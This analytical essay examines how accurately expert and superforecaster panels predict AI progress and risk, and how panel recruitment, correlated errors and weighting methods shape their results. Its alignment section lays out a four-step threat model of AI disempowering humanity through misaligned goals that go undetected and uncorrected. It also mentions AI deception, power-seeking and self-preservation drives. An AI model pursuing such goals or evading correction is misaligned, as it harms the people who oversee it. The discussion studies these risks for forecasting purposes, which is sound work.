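Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They included questions on four AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. The next table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on the four benchmarks.

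| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have missed on all of them. The evidence for the specialists is therefore closer to a single ratio of two to four than to the odds of about 65 to 1 that come from multiplying the four ratios as if the questions were independent.

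The specialists' advantage disappeared when the institute counted all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. This may be partly because the specialists expected faster progress in other technologies too. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. General optimism about technology would have made people's forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, even if they had no special knowledge of either.

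Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities.

### Similar forecasts, unknown accuracy

In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists make slightly different forecasts, but this doesn't show which group is more accurate. Groups with similar forecasts will get similar scores, good or bad. The typical economist on the panel has 2,200 citations and the typical computer scientist 7,100, but comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of citations because they also differ in many other ways.

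LEAP should eventually provide a real test. Its questions have detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a plan to compare the accuracy of the four groups, but neither that report nor the institute's summaries of the fourth and eighth surveys include accuracy scores for the groups.

The early signs resemble the XPT results. In the survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI system would score 14 per cent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems,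 according to a note under the post, so 33 per cent means five correct answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

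| Group | Average, 2025 | Average, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did and closed half the gap between the two groups. This suggests that the experts' earlier view was nearer to what both groups came to believe, though both could still be wrong. By 2026 the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. They thought that by 2028 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts said 2030. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

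All three groups also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low, and AI had almost eight months left to exceed the other two.

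### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2025, LEAP asked its expert panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60 per cent for 2040. A quarter gave more than 81 per cent and another quarter less than 30. For 2030, according to the technology writer Bazir, the panel gave 20 per cent.

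The event happened about a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the announcement the next day. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with help from Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it.

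A common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The panel's forecasts for the same event score very differently. Its 60 per cent forecast for 2040 scores 0.16, which looks good, while its 20 per cent forecast for 2030 scores 0.64, which looks very poor.

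The forecast for 2030 is more informative. If the experts thought the breakthrough was equally likely in each of the five years, 20 per cent by 2030 implies only about 4 per cent for any single year, so the speed of the result surprised them, though events that unlikely do happen. Suppose a rival panel had given 50 per cent for 2030. The outcome is 2.5 times as likely on the rival's forecast, so a reader who began by trusting both panels equally should go from 50 to about 71 per cent confidence that the rival is the better guide, which is still far from proof.

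The second breakthrough adds little to this, because the question needed only one solved problem and both proofs came from the same rapid improvement in AI. The outcome also can't show whether the most cited panellists did better than the rest, because the institute's published quartiles cover all the experts together.

Other forecasters expected much the same. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, 17 people gave about a 26 per cent chance that an AI would solve one of the problems before 2030. Their question was stricter, since the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.

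Scoring forecasters before the deadline can also mislead, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can close early only if it happens. Suppose a panel answers 100 such questions and half of the events will eventually happen. After a year, perhaps three have happened. A person who gave 99 per cent to everything would have an almost perfect record, though half of their forecasts will turn out badly wrong. A fair comparison has to rely on questions whose deadlines have passed.

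### How a lopsided panel can be right

A panel that is unrepresentative of its field can still give a good average forecast, because individual errors can partly cancel. In the experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, the average of 208 academics' forecasts beat 96 per cent of the academics. For any one version of the instructions, about 37 per cent of the academics beat the average, but they were mostly different people from version to version.

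How much cancels depends on how far people make the same mistakes. If each member's typical error is s, the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, and the panel has N members, then the typical error of the average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

When errors are independent, ρ is zero and the average keeps improving as the panel grows, but when they are correlated, the error never falls below s√ρ, however large the panel. Although the formula is for a slightly different measure of error than DellaVigna and Pope used, it fits their results closely with ρ at 0.3.

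| Forecasts in the average | Actual error (points) | Formula, ρ = 0.3 | Formula, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 | 112 | 76 |
| 20 | 99 | 98 | 38 |
| 208 | 93 | 93 | 12 |

Most of the gain came from the first five people. At a correlation of 0.3, all 208 academics were worth about as much as three or four independent ones. Goldman warned about experts who follow one another, and a similar effect can be measured here. The academics had read much of the same research, which is enough to produce shared mistakes even when nobody copies anyone.

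Overrepresenting a group shifts a panel's average only to the extent that the group forecasts differently from everyone else. Twenty-eight per cent of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to improve the world, compared with 14 per cent of the people the institute had targeted. If their forecasts were 10 points higher than everyone else's, the extra members would raise the panel's average by 1.4 points. When the institute reduced the weight of these respondents to match their share of the target group, the results did not change meaningfully.

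Shared training is more dangerous because it can bias a whole panel in the same direction. In the XPT, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated language models, and no way of averaging their forecasts would have removed the error. Survey design can have a similar effect. LEAP gives panellists historical figures with each question, which helps busy people but also gives everyone the same starting point. This may be one reason experts, superforecasters and the public gave such similar answers about the length of software tasks.

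A citation ranking could choose better individual forecasters and still produce a worse panel if their errors are more correlated. Suppose the members of a broad panel of 76 have a typical error of 20 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 11 points. Suppose a panel of 76 highly cited researchers has a typical individual error of only 18 points, but a correlation of 0.5 because many of them worked in the same few laboratories. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 13 points. Each of them would need a typical error below 16 points to match the broad panel. These correlations are invented, and highly cited researchers may disagree with one another as much as anyone else does.

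### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of AI forecasts by the forecasters' citation counts. ESPAI's breakdown by citations compares opinions, mostly about events decades away. The XPT compares specialists with superforecasters, regardless of the specialists' citation counts.

The Forecasting Research Institute could test this with data it already collects. It has citation counts for nearly all of its 76 computer scientists, and it will know how accurate each of them was. With so few people, the test would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.3 or more between citations and accuracy, so it could easily miss one the size of the pooled 0.18 from the Burgman workshops. AI Impacts could run a larger test, since about 250 people forecast each of ESPAI's individual tasks, and machines will reach more of those milestones every year. Among highly cited researchers,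 both tests would include only those who agree to answer surveys.

Even a clear result on near-term questions might not carry over to questions about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants' accuracy did not help identify whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. The next group of XPT questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the specialists gave a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

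## What expertise do questions about AI alignment need?

When organisers can't use past accuracy to choose forecasters for questions about long-term risks, they can still work out what a forecaster would need to know to answer those questions well. This is hardest for questions about alignment, whose answers depend on whether advanced AI systems will pursue the goals people intend and whether anyone will notice and correct the failures.

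### Taking one question apart

Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance that advanced AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2100. On one common account, four things have to happen:

1. AI systems become capable enough to take control away from people.
2. Training gives some of these systems goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Developers fail to detect the problem, or fail to fix it, while the systems are still easy to correct.
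4. Companies and governments respond too slowly or too weakly to stop them.

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the answer is the product of the four. A forecaster who gives 80, 50, 50 and 25 per cent gets 5 per cent, the median answer to most of ESPAI's extinction questions. Raising the first figure to 100 per cent would raise the product only to 6.25 per cent, while lowering the second from 50 to 10 would reduce it to 1 per cent. The product covers only one route, since a dictator could also seize power with perfectly obedient AI systems.

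| Step | Who knows most about it | Coverage by a machine-learning citation ranking | A recent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machine-learning researchers, staff who train the largest models, economists who study computing and investment | Good, apart from company staff who don't publish | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 (ESPAI 2023) |
| Goals | Alignment researchers, specialists in reinforcement learning and in the inner workings of neural networks | Partial | Less than an even chance that some leading systems in 2043 will act to gain power (ESPAI 2023) |
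| Detection | People who test models for deception, security engineers, safety auditors | Poor | 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 could know an AI's true reasons for a choice (ESPAI 2023) |
| Response | Regulators, lawyers, political scientists, company managers | Almost none | Even chance that the US, UK or EU restricts an AI release on safety grounds by 2030 (LEAP 2026) |

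The ranking covers only part of the second step, because most alignment papers are too new to have many citations. It includes people who work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and many of them understand how a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour. It covers the third step poorly because much of the work appears in reports by companies and testing organisations.

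A machine-learning professor has no special advantage on the fourth step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026. Panellists who expected restrictions on model releases to come late argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as a restriction for LEAP's question because the company had already released them. A lawyer who works on export controls could judge the panellists' argument better than an expert on image recognition.

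Capability still matters a great deal to the final answer. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge whether slow or rapid progress is more likely, but the two estimates of catastrophe depend on the other three steps.

### How well do researchers know the subject?

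The closest evidence comes from ESPAI, a survey of conference authors whom the organisers hadn't ranked by citations. The organisers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reports that only 10.3 per cent chose the highest of five answers, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the results considered this a bigger complication than the survey's low response rate.

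For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. They rated their own familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale, so the survey didn't test whether they understood the terms. The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
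|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
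| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how many variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Thirty-seven per cent knew at least a little about it. The last two rows also show that people can work in machine learning for years without learning some of its standard terms.

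Someone can know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A researcher could also do excellent work on detecting deception without knowing about coherent extrapolated volition, a philosophical proposal from 2004. The figures for scalable oversight are more troubling because scalable oversight is a practical problem and central to the third step.

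The safety researchers in the sample were, in turn, less familiar with the machine-learning terms than the other respondents were, though the sample included at most about ten safety researchers.

ESPAI's answers on extinction also contain a contradiction. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely. Yet Grace and colleagues, who put the two questions to different random groups, report a median of 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the broader one, with means of 19.4 and 16.2 per cent. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, and people who had already worked out an estimate would be less swayed by the wording.

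Many of these researchers nevertheless doubt other people's understanding. When the organisers asked 671 of them to what extent concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 per cent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Does knowledge cause worry?

People who knew the safety terms in Field's survey tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If so, a panel needs specialists, just as a panel on computer security needs security experts and not just programmers. Field takes this comparison from the computer scientist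 Roman Yampolskiy.

However, the connection is weak, as a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The comparison on turning AI off also rests on about 25 people who knew the term. Some of them were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so they were probably worried before they learned the vocabulary.

Field ran a small experiment that could have separated the two explanations. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The texts changed opinions only slightly, and the differences between their effects weren't statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and five minutes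 of reading is a poor substitute for studying a subject.

Critics of specialist panels argue that people enter alignment work because they are already worried, so an organiser who recruits them partly chooses the answer. By Goldman's test for a second opinion, a specialist's worry is evidence of danger only if they would have been less likely to worry if AI were safe. If a book convinced them at 19 and led them to choose this career, their opinion today may add little to the book's argument. Someone who joined as a sceptic and became worried after running experiments provides better evidence, as does someone who joined worried and became less so.

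Being drawn to the field by an argument doesn't disqualify alignment specialists, since the argument may have been correct. AI researchers in general are not neutral either, because people who expect a technology to fail or cause disaster are less likely to spend their careers building it.

### An audience that was already worried

An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 shows how strongly people can self-select. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

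Before the talk began, the audience's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 50.5 per cent. ESPAI's respondents gave a mean of 16.2 per cent to nearly the same question. The Harvard version included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention, which removes most of the fourth step and should raise the estimate. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the two polls. The 34-point gap probably also reflects who chose to attend a talk about a book with that title.

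Knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap. Before the event, people who had read a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as those who had read little, though the second group had only 16 people. An organiser who recruited panellists at such an event would get very high estimates from newcomers and well-read people alike.

The hour of talk and discussion raised the mean estimate by about six points, to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The poll was anonymous, but some people may still have given the answer they thought Soares wanted, since he was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

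The audience was mostly members of the public, so the study can't show how much self-selection there is among alignment researchers. It does show that recruiting people through an event can change an estimate much more than an hour of argument does.

### When the mix of people hardly matters

ESPAI's headline result barely depends on people with a special interest in the subject. Respondents who had thought little about it gave the same median as everyone else. Even if all 10.3 per cent of respondents with a particular interest had answered above the median, removing them would shift the median to the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5 per cent for one of the survey's two sets of extinction questions.

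The median is so stable because many people chose 5 per cent, a popular round number, and it can stay there while the answers above it change a good deal. Some who chose 5 per cent may have meant only that the chance was small. Grace and colleagues also observe that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers.

LEAP's results were similarly stable when the institute gave less weight to respondents with ties to effective altruism. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that this weighting cut their share from 28 to 12 per cent, slightly below the 14 per cent target.

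The institute deliberately counted ties to effective altruism broadly. It included anyone whose employer had ever had funding from the movement, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or on threats to humanity's survival, even if they had no connection to the movement. Reducing this group's weight therefore also reduces the weight of alignment specialists. The panel loses almost nothing from this on a question about electricity use, but on a question about what goals training produces, the adjustment would remove some of the panel's most relevant knowledge along with some bias.

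### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that the choice of people can matter. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

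The two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% |

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about the profession. The gap remained after the debate, which is more informative. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited growing attention from governments and the public, a development outside the project that had changed their minds about the fourth step.

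The groups agreed on the step that a citation ranking covers best. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people at thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically important areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88. Nearly all the disagreement must therefore lie in the three later steps. If each group had given those steps equal probabilities, the concerned participants would have put each at about 61 per cent and the sceptics at about 11. These figures give overall probabilities of about 20 per cent (0.88 × 0.61³) and 0.12 per cent (0.90 × 0.11³). This is a rough guide, because the participants didn't forecast these exact steps.

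Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement. Three are how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond, and these largely match the four steps. The fourth is whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. That question matters more for extinction than for loss of control, and experts on disease or food supplies could say more about it than computer scientists.

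Some of the disagreement may not come from differences in expertise. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after people arrived. Knowing more about neural networks cannot settle which comparison fits AI.

The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. For a wider set of very bad outcomes during the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the median forecasts were 30 per cent for sceptics and 40 per cent for concerned participants. Some sceptics regarded a 1 per cent risk by 2100 as high.

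### How a median can hide the mix

These two groups allow a simple calculation of what recruitment can do. Suppose a panel consists only of people who give 20 per cent and people who give 0.12 per cent. If 14 per cent of the panel are worried, the mean is

0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 0.12 = 2.9 per cent.

If their share doubles to 28 per cent, as the share of people tied to effective altruism did in LEAP, the mean becomes 5.7 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

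| Worried share of the panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.9% | 0.12% |
| 28% | 5.7% | 0.12% |
| 49% | 9.9% | 0.12% |
| 51% | 10.3% | 20% |

The worried group doesn't affect the median until it forms a majority, when the median jumps from one camp's answer to the other's. The median summarises a typical panellist's view well, and a few extreme answers can't distort it. But a policymaker who considers every panellist equally likely to be right should use the mean, which doubles in this example while the median stays the same.

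Real panels are less divided. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave a median of 5 per cent in 2026 for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. If the worried people gave 20 per cent and everyone else gave 5, doubling the worried share from 14 to 28 per cent would raise the mean from 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. That is a smaller proportional change, but still about two percentage points.

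The effect also depends on how far apart the two camps in the debate were on each question. They were about 20 points apart on existential risk, so the doubling moves the mean by 2.8 points. They were only two points apart on whether AI would surpass people at thinking by 2100, so the same doubling would move a mean forecast of about 90 per cent by 0.3 points.

LEAP's results changed little when the institute tested its weights on the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. This is because people who disagree about extinction can still agree about how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. The institute also reported most of those results as medians, which would have hidden part of any difference.

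LEAP's 2026 questions on catastrophe are closer to alignment, but they still leave some of it out. Panellists forecast events that kill more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. An AI system that took control without killing anyone would not count, although alignment researchers worry about exactly that failure. Panellists could give a low forecast because they trust the systems' goals, or because they expect a takeover to kill fewer people. The early test of the weights can't show how adding many more alignment specialists would change that forecast.

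## Which panel designs would represent that expertise better?

Organisers who have already recruited a lopsided panel can keep its members and weight their answers differently. Those starting a new panel can also draw names from different sources, which costs more but fixes problems that weighting can't.

### Weighting the answers

Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of the people invited to LEAP but 8 per cent of those who answered. An analyst can restore their share by giving each of them a weight of 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else a weight of 82/92, or 0.89. In a panel of 100, the eight laboratory staff then count as 18 people and the other 92 count as 82.

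The correction makes the average noisier, because more of it depends on a few people. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss. If w is each person's weight, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 114, so the effective sample size is 10,000/114, or about 88. The weighted average is roughly as precise as a plain average of 88 people's answers.

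Raking extends this to several traits. An analyst corrects the weights for one trait, then the next, which partly undoes the earlier correction, and repeats the process until all the shares are right. The Forecasting Research Institute used seven traits: years of experience, age, ties to effective altruism, gender, continent, education and employment at a leading laboratory. It also gave computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists equal weight as groups.

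Two traits are enough to show the process. Suppose a panel of 100 has eight laboratory staff, four of whom have ties to effective altruism, and 24 of the other 92 members have such ties. The targets are 18 per cent for laboratory staff and 14 per cent for people with ties.

| Step | Laboratory staff | People with ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| Correct for laboratory staff | 18.0% | 30.4% |
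| Correct for ties | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Correct for laboratory staff again | 18.0% | 14.4% |
| Correct for ties again | 17.9% | 14.0% |

After another round or two, both shares match their targets. The four laboratory staff without ties now count as 3.3 people each, and the 24 other people with ties count as 0.4 each. The effective sample size has fallen to about 76.

In LEAP, weighting raised the share of laboratory staff to only 16 per cent. It also moved the share of people with a postgraduate degree from 77 to 79 per cent, away from the target of 75. Raking matches every target when run to convergence, so the institute presumably limited the weights, as pollsters often do to stop a few respondents from dominating the results.

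*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* measures the effect of weighting on the forecasts by dividing the change in each median by the standard deviation of the answers. In each of the first three surveys, the typical change for experts was zero. The largest was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations, in the survey about science. If forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would lower the median by almost eight points, so weighting can matter for a single question even when it has little effect overall.

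### People whom no weight can bring back

Weighting only changes how much each panelist's answer counts, so if nobody on a panel tests AI models for deception, weighting cannot add the judgement of someone who does.

The institute took its targets from its first list of 1,773 people. It later expanded the list to 4,013, and the people it added receive weights but don't affect the targets. If the first list had too few alignment specialists, weighting would push the panel towards the same shortage. The seven traits used for weighting don't include subfield. The closest trait is ties to effective altruism, and the weights for that trait reduce the influence of alignment specialists.

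Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble those with the same traits who didn't, which is doubtful for company staff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that several LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. On those questions, weighting makes up for the missing answers of the best-informed people by counting their colleagues' answers more.

### Drawing names from several lists

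Organisers can reach more kinds of experts by drawing names from several lists and deciding in advance how many seats to give each subfield, career stage, region and type of employer. Pew Research Center drew names for its expert survey from 21 conferences on technical research, ethics, business, health care, finance and government. It included meetings for under-represented groups at NeurIPS because it worried about missing women and Black and Hispanic researchers.

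In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on making AI reliable and secure into 105 sub-areas and consulted about 15 specialists on the divisions. For each sub-area, they found papers that exemplified it and invited the first authors. After inviting 470 people, they invited 45 more in sub-areas with few responses. One good paper was enough for an invitation, so researchers with few citations had a fair chance. The sub-areas include tests for deception and the monitoring of AI agents, which a citation ranking covers poorly, but not governance.

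*Expert Survey* also shows the main weakness of a detailed map, which is that few people rate each sub-area. Only 53 people answered, and their 546 assessments come to about five per sub-area. The top-ranked sub-area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect 5 for importance from three people.

Recruiting from conference attendees can bring more governance experts onto a panel. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited mainly from the attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI. People qualified with one published paper or a senior position in a relevant organisation, so officials and managers didn't need a citation record. Of the 93 who answered the survey, 32 worked mainly on technical questions, 26 on the social side of the technology, 25 on governance and 10 on ethics and values. The sample leaned towards Western countries, so organisers would need other lists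 to reach more people elsewhere.

The overlap between lists can also be used to estimate how many people all of them miss. Suppose one list of alignment researchers has 400 names, another has 300, and 100 names appear on both. The first list contains a third of the people on the second. If the lists are independent, it should also contain about a third of the whole field, which would then have about 1,200 people. The two lists together have 600 names, so half the field would be missing. Real lists are seldom independent, because well-known people tend to appear on both. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the field too small, so the lists probably miss more than half.

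Building the lists takes weeks of work. People on several lists would be more likely to be invited unless the organisers first merge the lists and remove duplicates. The usual objection is that somebody has to choose the lists and their shares.

### Correcting the ranking, drawing lots or asking colleagues

A field-normalised ranking is the smallest change to a citation-based panel. In the earlier example of two equally large subfields, one with three times the citations of the other, it would change the split of 100 invitations from about 93 and 7 to about 50 each. It takes only a few days of computing, but the result depends on how the database defines fields, and the ranking still excludes anyone without publications. None of the surveys described earlier has used such a ranking, so its effect on forecasts is unknown.

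Organisers can also draw recent authors at random. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, did this in May 2024 with people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022. The researchers emailed 10,550 authors. Of the 9,407 whose emails arrived, 582 took part, or about 6 per cent. At that rate, a panel of 200 needs about 3,200 working addresses. Limiting the draw to first authors would reach more of the people who do the experiments.

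A random draw gives everyone on the list the same chance of being chosen, so it represents a profession well but includes few specialists. By Silva's count, 6.4 per cent of papers at leading conferences in 2025 were about safety, so a random panel of 200 would include about 13 people from that area.

Peer nomination is the easiest way to find experts whom no database lists. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each person it invited to name two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. Asking for opponents makes it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel. An organiser could also give priority to people nominated by those who disagree with them. Colleagues' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in the Burgman workshops, so nominations are better for finding experts than for ranking them.

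### Testing what people know

A short test could show which respondents understand a question, whatever their job title or citation count. Field's list of eight terms is a useful starting point because he chose terms of increasing difficulty, from textbook titles to specialist ideas. He took the safety terms from literature reviews and the machine-learning terms from Stanford courses. But respondents only rated their own familiarity with the terms, and in the Burgman workshops, self-ratings and colleagues' ratings were equally weak guides to accuracy.

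A better test would ask questions with known answers. For example, it could describe how researchers rewarded a model during training and ask which unwanted behaviour appeared. DellaVigna and Pope found that a single small forecasting task was a better guide to academics' accuracy than their CVs, which suggests that a few well-chosen questions can be informative. Writing and testing ten questions might take a month, and answering them might take about ten minutes.

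The main objection to a test on alignment is that it could favour people who know the vocabulary of one community, which is more worried about AI than most. Questions about experimental results would be fairer than questions about terms, since a sceptic can know what happened in an experiment and still think it unimportant. Respondents could also ask a chatbot for the answers. Organisers can reduce the incentive to cheat by using the scores to group people for comparison, not to decide who joins the panel.

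### Cooke's classical model

Performance weighting uses measured accuracy, and its best-known form is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the procedure:

1. The analyst asks each expert about ten quantities from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon know.
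2. For each quantity, the expert gives five numbers. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value lies below the lowest number, and 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent chances that it lies below the others.
3. The five numbers create six bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the bands should contain about 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5 per cent of the true values.
4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least this much through bad luck.
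5. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over the range of everyone's answers.
6. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

To find the calibration score, the analyst compares the observed share s in each band with the expected share p. For N questions, the statistic is

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

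and the analyst looks it up in a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| Expert | True values in the six bands, from lowest to highest | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0, 2, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Overconfident | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 15.1 | 0.01 |

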